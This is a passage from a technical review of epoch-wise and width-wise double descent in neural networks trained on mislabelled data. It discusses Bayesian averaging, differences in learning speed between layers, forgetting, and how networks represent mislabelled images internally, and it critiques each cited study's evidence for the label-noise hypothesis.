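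MultiSWAG approximates Bayesian model averaging. It extends an existing method, SWAG, which describes the region of good weights around one trained network with a Gaussian distribution and samples further networks from it. MultiSWAG does this for several independently trained networks and averages the predictions of all the sampled networks.

They tested it on ResNet-18s of varying width on CIFAR-100:

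| Corrupted labels | Independent SWAG models | Networks in the average | Test error of MultiSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100 | Falls throughout |
| 10% | 5 | 100 | Falls throughout |
| 20% | 10 | 200 | Falls throughout |

Networks trained with plain SGD showed double descent, especially with corrupted labels. At 20% corruption, SWAG on its own still had a clear peak, even though it also averages 20 networks. Those networks are all close to one trained network, so they presumably make similar mistakes. Only averaging across independent training runs removed the peak, as one would expect if the peak comes from disagreement between runs.

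However, Wilson and Izmailov don't report the training error of the networks they averaged. In another experiment, they turned off weight decay and data augmentation and lowered the learning rate so that networks would fit random labels, but they mention no such changes for the width experiment. The peak under SGD suggests that the SGD-trained networks came close to fitting their labels, but the networks sampled with SWAG may fit them less well. The result therefore doesn't show that an average of networks that fit every label has no peak.

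### The universal-compression account

In their main experiment, Cheng and Spiegel also use Bayesian averaging, and they offer a theory of why the peak goes away. The theory draws on universal compression, the study of how compactly data can be encoded when the parameters of its source are unknown. A predictor that gives a label probability q can encode it in log(1/q) nats, using the natural logarithm. The test cross-entropy is therefore the average code length, and its excess over the shortest possible average measures how badly the network predicts.

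They prove that this excess is at most the sum of four terms:

- **Approximation and shift**: how much the excess loss changes if the closest distribution that the model can express replaces the true one.
- **Batch regret**: the worst-case loss that even the best possible predictor suffers from not knowing the parameters.
- **Prior cost**: the additional worst-case loss from using a particular Bayesian prior.
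- **The gap between maximum likelihood and Bayes**: the worst-case additional loss from committing to the single setting of the weights that best fits the training labels, as standard training does, instead of averaging over plausible settings.

Batch regret can only grow as the model class grows, so the second descent must come from the other three terms. With entirely random labels, the first of these is zero, because a network whose last layer is all zeros gives every class the same probability, which is the correct prediction.

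To estimate the Bayesian average, they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every SGD step so that the weights keep moving among plausible values. At each width, they ran eight chains for 200,000 steps and kept the predictions from ten points in the second half of each chain, so the average combines 80 networks.

With 20% of the labels redrawn, standard training produced a peak in test loss, but the SGLD average showed no pronounced peak. With entirely random labels at width 14, the loss was 8.659 nats for standard training and 2.303 for the SGLD average. If the chains sampled perfectly, the difference of 6.356 nats would be a lower bound on the last of the four terms. Cheng and Spiegel reasonably conclude that this gap is a major contributor to the peak, but they don't estimate the batch regret or the prior cost and don't know how tight their bound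 is.

#### Did the chains fit the wrong labels?

They don't report the training loss of the SGLD chains, but the result for random labels suggests that these networks had not memorised the labels. The networks' averaged prediction has a loss of 2.303, the same as uniform guessing. If 80 networks were each confident in an independent random class, their average would have a loss of about 2.37, and the similarity between networks from the same chain would raise it further. The individual networks must therefore have given nearly equal probabilities to every class on test images, which is hard to imagine for CNNs that had fitted 50,000 random labels.

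In that case, the SGLD average, like ridge and early stopping, avoids the peak at least partly by not fitting the labels. In linear regression, the Bayesian average under a Gaussian prior is exactly the ridge solution. Averages of ordinary SGD networks are less effective at removing the peak, but they are better evidence about the noise hypothesis.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Averaging rules out the simplest version of the noise hypothesis, that fitting wrong labels by itself raises test error at the threshold. Wrong labels could still raise test error by making the networks disagree. At the threshold, each network may have to distort its predictions to fit the same wrong labels, and the distortions may differ between networks.

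*Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) studies solvable random-feature models with label noise as strong as the signal. Averaging the predictions of ten models with different random features suppressed the divergence of both the variance due to noise and the variance due to initial weights. Most of the error that noise caused at the interpolation threshold was therefore specific to each model's random features.

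Wrong labels can make trained networks disagree, and so can correct labels that the networks can't predict. When the labels are entirely random, the networks have only noise to fit, so noise must account for all of their disagreement beyond what the random starting weights would produce anyway. In the odd-or-even experiment of Geiger and colleagues, nearly all the labels were correct and the networks still disagreed enough to produce a peak.

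For datasets such as CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise, the share due to each source is still unknown. Measuring it would require training ensembles of the same networks at several noise rates, including zero, and giving all members the same corrupted labels at each rate. Comparing the gap between the average error of single networks and the error of a large ensemble across these rates would show how much disagreement each increase in noise adds at the threshold.

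## How networks fit mislabelled examples, over training and inside the layers

As a large network of fixed width trains on partly wrong labels, its test error often falls, rises to a peak and falls again. Researchers can follow the mislabelled images from epoch to epoch, so they get a closer view than a width sweep provides of what the network is doing while its test error rises.

Networks mostly learn the correct labels first. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), fully connected networks predicted the true class for 96.3% of the mislabelled images after five epochs at a 20% noise rate, and for 82.8% at 80% noise. They began to memorise the wrong labels around epochs 10 to 12 and were about halfway through by epochs 18 to 23. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, then declined.

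Theunissen, Davel and Barnard (2020), in *Benign interpolation of noise in deep learning*, found the same order in networks with ten hidden layers, trained on MNIST and two similar datasets. At the epoch with the lowest validation error, the networks had fitted nearly all the correct labels and few of the wrong ones. The validation error then rose, and fell slightly near the point where the networks fitted all the training labels.

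They also corrupted images instead of labels, replacing the images with random noise or with pictures from another dataset. The networks fitted these images, but the validation error had no peak over training. This gives the noise hypothesis some support, since a network has to memorise each random-noise image separately. But such images, like the shuffled ones in the self-adaptive experiments, look nothing like the validation images, and Theunissen and colleagues suspect that this is why fitting them caused no peak.

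### Parts of a model that learn at different speeds

Self-adaptive training stops the rise in test error by replacing the labels. Two other groups removed the peak in test error during training without changing any of the wrong labels.

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, start from linear regression with many more examples than features, trained by gradient descent from zero. Feature i has variance σᵢ², true coefficient θᵢ and step size ηᵢ, and v is the variance of the label noise divided by the number of examples. After t steps, feature i contributes approximately

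σᵢ²θᵢ²(1 − ηᵢσᵢ²)^(2t) + v(1 − (1 − ηᵢσᵢ²)^t)²

to the test error. The first term is the signal that the model has yet to learn, which shrinks. The second is the noise it has picked up, which grows. Each feature therefore has its own U-shaped curve, and the curve reaches its bottom sooner when ηᵢσᵢ² is large.

In their example, two features have coefficients 1.5 and 10, standard deviations 1 and 0.15, and the same step size of 0.05. Both carry the same amount of signal, but the model learns the first about 44 times as fast. With heavy noise (v = 2), the formula gives these values, leaving out the constant noise in the test labels:

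| Step | Fast feature | Slow feature | Total | Total without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 | 2.61 |
| 76 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 3.83 | 1.90 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The total error falls, rises and falls again because the fast feature has already fitted its noise while the slow one is still learning signal. The error then rises once more. Without noise it only falls, and with these two features a peak requires v to be at least about 0.7. Giving the slow feature a step size 44 times as large lines up the two curves, which removes the peak and reduces the lowest error from 3.06 to 2.12.

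In this model, noise makes the error rise, but a peak followed by a second descent also requires different learning speeds. As in the regression models with missing features, signal that the features can't express would add to v just as label noise does. The model has far fewer features than examples, so it never interpolates, and its peak can't be the one at the interpolation threshold.

Heckel and Yilmaz also trained a two-layer network on data from a linear function with no label noise. Test error still peaked over training time when both layers had the same step size and initial scale, and making the second layer learn more slowly removed the peak. This contradicts the strong reading, that a peak requires wrong labels, but only for peaks over training time in regression. This small simulation doesn't show that an image classifier would do the same.

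Other theoretical papers also link the peak to learning speed. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) derives it from features that a model learns at different time-scales, and *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) adds a possible further cause that single-layer models lack.

Heckel and Yilmaz trained the five-layer CNN and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In the CNN, the last layer learned faster than the convolutional layers. Reducing its step size removed the peak and lowered the best test error reached during training. In ResNet-18, reducing the step size of the later half of the layers also removed the peak. Wrong labels are therefore not enough to produce a peak over training time, since the relative speed of the layers matters too. However, the slowed layers may also have fitted the wrong labels later or less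 closely, so the noise hypothesis could still explain these results.

#### The peak over time and the peak over width

Heckel and Yilmaz found that the CNN's variance kept growing throughout training, whereas variance rises and then falls as width increases. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the test error of ResNet-18 on the original CIFAR-100 labels has a peak over width but none over training time. Evidence that wrong labels cause the peak over training time is therefore only indirect evidence about how test error changes with capacity.

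### How much noise the peak over training time needs

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, trained ResNet-18s of four widths (k = 4, 32, 64 and 92) on CIFAR-10 with 0% to 10% label noise, using ten random seeds per setting. Without added noise, test error fell throughout training at every width. In the two wider networks, test error had a small peak at 2.5% noise and a strong one at higher rates. The two narrower networks had little or no peak at any noise rate.

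This is good support for the strong reading for training time on CIFAR-10, because the network, data and schedule stayed the same and the peak appeared only once enough labels were wrong. The 2.5% threshold is less certain, because the peak there was about as large as the random fluctuations in test error, which could hide a smaller peak. The error rate of CIFAR-10's original labels is below 1%, which would be well under the threshold.

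Stephenson and Lee left out CIFAR-100 because its labels are too noisy and ambiguous for studying small amounts of noise. That was reasonable for their purpose, but they therefore tested only an easy dataset, where the rival view also predicts little or no peak without noise.

Their explanation is similar to that of Heckel and Yilmaz. They assume that noise affects the features a network learns quickly, while some slower features are informative and nearly free of noise. Test error rises as the network picks up noise through the fast features, then falls as it learns the slow ones. In their linear model, too, the peak requires noise above a threshold.

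#### Removing the slow features

Stephenson and Lee tested this by removing detail from the training images. Principal component analysis splits images into patterns ordered by how much they vary across the dataset, and the first 100 patterns account for 90% of the variation in CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18 on images rebuilt from these 100 patterns, with 10% label noise according to the paper's text and 20% according to a caption. The peak in test error over training time disappeared. The network could still fit the training set, including the wrong labels, but its test error was higher.

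The network fits the wrong labels without a peak in test error, but this may not count against the noise hypothesis. In Stephenson and Lee's model, the slow features produce the second descent, so removing them should leave an error curve that falls and then rises for good. The wrong labels may therefore have done as much harm as before, without the later drop in error that would make a peak.

#### Skipping to the end for the last layer

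Their other method changes the training by replacing the network's last layer, at each epoch, with a formula's approximation of what that layer would become if it trained forever on the current features. The peak in test error over training time disappeared at every noise rate from 0% to 40%. With label noise, the error was also lower than under standard training.

They present this as a counterexample to the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues, which predicts a peak whenever a training procedure goes from fitting part of its training set to fitting all of it. It is a counterexample only if the network with the replaced layer eventually fits the training set, and they compare only test error. At the standard width, the last layer receives 512 features, about one for every 98 training images. Least squares on so few features can't fit thousands of random labels unless the earlier layers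 have already encoded them. The replaced layer may therefore fail to fit most wrong labels for much of training, in which case the noise hypothesis also predicts that the peak will vanish.

### What improves during the second descent

The late improvement in test error could mean that a network undoes the damage from the wrong labels, or that it learns something new. Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, separate the two by following individual test images. For an epoch e, F is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly at e but wrongly at the end of training, and L is the share for which the reverse is true. Then

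final accuracy = accuracy at epoch e + L − F.

With label noise, networks forgot many test images while they memorised the wrong labels. The images they learned to classify correctly during the later improvement were mostly others that they had got wrong before. Most of the losses therefore remained, but the new gains outweighed them. Stern and colleagues attribute these gains to learning from difficult images with correct labels, because most of the high-loss images the network was fitting at this stage were correctly labelled. However, correct labels usually outnumber wrong ones, so this majority is weaker evidence than it seems.

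Networks also forgot test images without added label noise. On CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, F was above zero even while accuracy kept improving, and on ImageNet it was higher for larger networks. This fits the weak reading well, in which some forgetting happens anyway and label noise increases it until it exceeds what the network is learning. But the original labels of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet contain many mistakes, so the experiment can't show that forgetting would happen with perfect labels.

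*Two Speeds of Learning* traces part of the damage from label noise to the last layer. During double descent over training time, a linear classifier fitted separately on the last hidden layer scored higher on clean labels than the network itself, so the network's last layer was not making full use of the features. The features also got worse, with the classes becoming harder to separate as test accuracy fell. While test accuracy recovered, the last layer's updates followed the noisy labels more closely than the clean ones.

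That last finding is hard to reconcile with Stern and colleagues' account, in which the network learns from correct labels during the recovery. But the two studies measure different things, and a few hard-to-fit wrong labels could dominate the last layer's updates while the hidden layers keep learning from many correct ones. Nobody seems to have made both measurements on the same network.

### Following clean and mislabelled images inside a network

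In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) computed the training loss separately for correctly labelled and mislabelled images. They used CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong and trained three fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers, which had roughly 3.7, 9.2 and 14.4 million weights respectively. They trained the largest for 100,000 epochs and the other two for a million.

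The largest network learned only the correct labels for the first 100 epochs. Between epochs 100 and 7,000 it fitted the wrong labels and its test loss rose. After epoch 7,000 its test loss fell again, although it now fitted the wrong labels well. The two smaller networks eventually fitted both groups of labels about as closely, but their test loss never had a second descent, so fitting every label is not enough to cause one. The phases are based on loss, so they don't show when the error rate improved.

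Kubo and colleagues then compared the average activations of, for example, frogs labelled "frog" with those of frogs labelled as something else. The two averages moved apart as the network fitted the wrong labels, most of all in the layers near the output. The separation began around epoch 1,000 in the two larger networks and epoch 30,000 in the smallest. The researchers suggest that a small part of a large network comes to handle the general pattern, leaving the rest free to store the exceptions.

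The explanation is plausible, but the separation is weak evidence for it. A network that outputs "frog" for some frogs and "ship" for others must give them different activations somewhere before the output, so the separation shows little more than that the network has fitted the wrong labels. The network with four hidden layers also separated the two groups about as much as the largest one did, but its test error had no second descent.

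Another finding has the same problem. In the largest network, one unit in the second hidden layer became more than ten times as active as is typical for the layer, at about the time test loss began to fall. Similar units appeared in the smaller networks just before the millionth epoch, again without a second descent. Kubo and colleagues report no runs with clean labels, so their study can't test whether the peak occurs only with label noise.

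#### Units that specialise

Theunissen and colleagues tested whether single units specialise in corrupted or clean images. For each unit and class, they took the training images that activate the unit and calculated the share c that was corrupted. Their measure of specialisation, 2|½ − c|, is 0 for an even mixture and 1 if the images are all corrupted or all clean. They found high values, particularly in later layers, and concluded that networks use separate units for noise and for real information.

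The measure needs a baseline, though, because at 20% noise a unit that responds equally to clean and mislabelled images has c = 0.2 and scores 0.6. A high score clearly indicates specialisation only when noise is near 50%.

### The neighbours of mislabelled images at different widths

Gu and colleagues measured something similar across widths, which is directly relevant to the error-capacity curve. For each mislabelled training image, they found the correctly labelled images with the most similar activations in the last hidden layer, and checked whether most of them belonged to the image's true class. If most of the neighbours of a ship labelled "frog" are ships, the network still represents it as a ship. The table gives the share of mislabelled images that passed this check, at added noise rates of 10% and 20%.

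| Network and data | Around the threshold | Wide networks |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, MNIST | About 70% | Nearly 100% |
| Five-layer CNN, CIFAR-10 | Below 60% | About 60% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Falls to zero | Zero |

In the first two networks, the share rose and fell with test accuracy as width increased. Gu and colleagues conclude that wide networks isolate each mislabelled example among correctly labelled examples of its true class, so the wrong label has little influence on predictions for new images. At the interpolation threshold, a network has too little capacity to do this.

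The ResNet-18 results contradict this, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. From the threshold onwards, the neighbours of a ship labelled "frog" were frogs, yet test error still fell as the networks got wider. So isolation in the last hidden layer can't be necessary for the second descent. They point out that when labels were noisy, wide CNNs had about five percentage points higher test accuracy than wide ResNets, which suggests that isolation helps, although the two architectures differ in many other ways.

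The MNIST result may also have a simpler explanation. Digits of the same class already look alike, so most mislabelled digits would have neighbours of their true class even if raw pixels were compared. A network with a very wide hidden layer can fit its training data while its weights change little from their random starting values, and it would then preserve these similarities. Applying the measure to untrained networks of the same widths would show how much of the near-100% figure comes from learning.

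Kubo and colleagues found that mislabelled images move away from correct images of their true class, which looks like the opposite of isolation. They suggest that Gu and colleagues' fully connected networks were too small for this to happen. The ResNet-18 results agree with theirs. Depth could also explain the difference, because a network with several hidden layers can start to represent ships mislabelled "frog" as frogs long before the last hidden layer.

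### How far a wrong label reaches

Gamba and colleagues studied how a network behaves close to each training image. They made copies of the image with some of its fine detail removed, and measured how sharply the loss changed along a path through these copies. Their main networks were five-layer CNNs of widths 1 to 64, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise for 4,000 epochs, without data augmentation or other regularisation.

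The loss was sharpest at the interpolation threshold, at width 15, and became much flatter in wider networks. Near the threshold, it was sharper around mislabelled images than around correctly labelled ones. In the widest networks it was flat around both, and the networks confidently gave altered copies of a mislabelled image its wrong label. This conflicts with the polynomial example of Nakkiran and colleagues, in which a very large model fits each noisy point with a narrow spike.

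On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, test error and sharpness both peaked near the threshold. Artificial noise therefore did not cause this sharpness peak, although mistakes in the original labels may have contributed to it.

Gamba and colleagues think the second descent comes mainly from the correctly labelled images. A network at the threshold doesn't predict reliably even around these images, but a wide network does. The wide network also predicts the wrong labels over larger regions around mislabelled images, but with 20% noise the gain around correctly labelled images outweighs this loss.

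#### Whether the two findings are compatible

Gu and colleagues suggest that a wide network confines the influence of a wrong label, while Gamba and colleagues suggest that it spreads the label over a wide region. Both can be true because the two studies measure distance in different spaces. The region in Gamba and colleagues' study consists of altered copies of one photograph. If a photograph of a ship is mislabelled "frog", the network can still classify it as a frog after it loses some fine detail, yet classify every other photograph of a ship correctly because those photographs lie outside the region. The region is wide compared with a spike but may contain almost no test images.

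A mislabelled example's activations needn't conflict with the network's output either. In the CNNs, a mislabelled ship can have other ships as its nearest neighbours and still differ from them in the one direction that the last layer uses to output "frog". In ResNet-18, the mislabelled ship's activations are already close to those of frogs, which is consistent with that output.

The interpretations are harder to combine than the measurements. If wrong labels have little influence on new images, a network should classify test images that resemble a mislabelled training image about as accurately as other test images, and less accurately if that influence spreads. Gamba and colleagues mention such a test but did not run it. Running it on both architectures, at the threshold and well beyond it, would show how much of the change in test error comes from test images close to mislabelled training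 images.

### Information in the hidden layers

*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* compares whole layers instead of single images. Umar and colleagues use the "information imbalance" from layer A to layer B. For each image, they find its nearest neighbour in A and see how that neighbour ranks by distance in B. With N images,

imbalance = (2/N) × the average rank in B,

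where the nearest image has rank 0. The result is near 0 if A predicts B's neighbours well and near 1 if the two layers are unrelated. The measure has a direction, so it can also show that one layer is more informative than the other.

They trained ten networks of each width on the same labels from different starting weights, then compared them on 2,000 test images. The networks with one hidden layer used 4,000 MNIST digits, and the CNNs used CIFAR-10. The imbalance between the last hidden layers of two such networks peaked along with test error. On MNIST, the peak almost disappeared without added label noise. In very wide networks, the imbalance approached zero at every noise rate.

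The scores that the network computes just before its final probabilities became nearly equivalent across wide networks only when the labels were clean. With noise, wide networks trained on the same wrong labels still produced different scores. At large widths, the hidden layers of networks trained on noisy labels were almost as informative as those of networks trained on clean labels. Most of the lasting effect of noise was therefore in the step from the last hidden layer to the output.

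This agrees with *Two Speeds of Learning* and with Göring and colleagues, who also found useful features behind a poor last layer. It doesn't conflict with Gu and colleagues' ResNet-18 result, which concerns mislabelled training images, because a network can represent new ships well and still treat particular training ships as frogs.

It is less clear that wide networks learn features that resist noise. If their hidden layers change little from their random starting values, the layers will resemble each other whatever the labels are. Umar and colleagues found that, in strongly overparameterised networks, a hidden layer trained on clean MNIST labels and an untrained random one could each be predicted well from the other. Training on entirely random labels, however, made the hidden layer less useful for classifying digits than an untrained one.

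Surprisingly, in narrow networks below the interpolation threshold, hidden layers trained with noisy labels were slightly more informative than those trained with clean labels. On MNIST, the networks trained with noisy labels also had lower test error. Noise was harmful only once the networks were about wide enough to fit it. Both the noise hypothesis and the rival view predict this.

### Why a matching peak doesn't identify the cause

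Loss sharpness and the disagreement between hidden layers both peak near the interpolation threshold, as test error does. Changing the width changes all three, so they could peak together without sharpness or layer disagreement causing the peak in test error.

Gamba and colleagues show most clearly that a smoother fit doesn't by itself reduce test error. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with every label random. Sharpness around the training images still peaked near the threshold and fell in wider networks, but test accuracy stayed close to chance throughout.

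They also corrupted 80% of the labels in 20 of CIFAR-100's classes and left the other 80 unchanged. Wide networks fitted all the training images smoothly. Test error showed double descent on the untouched classes but not on the corrupted ones, where fitting smoothly mostly spread wrong labels. This supports their view that smoothness helps only around correct labels. It doesn't show that noise caused the peak on the untouched classes, since CIFAR-100 has a peak without added noise.

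Stronger evidence would come from changing one of these quantities while holding width and labels fixed. The study of modular arithmetic came close to this, as test accuracy rose when the weights that had fitted wrong answers were filtered out. For image networks, a useful experiment would be to make a network at the interpolation threshold smoother around its correctly labelled images, while checking that it still fits every wrong label. If the peak in test error disappeared, that would suggest that fitting wrong labels does most of its harm by disturbing predictions around correctly labelled images. Repeating the experiment on a hard task with no wrong labels would show whether correct labels that are hard to fit cause the same disturbance.
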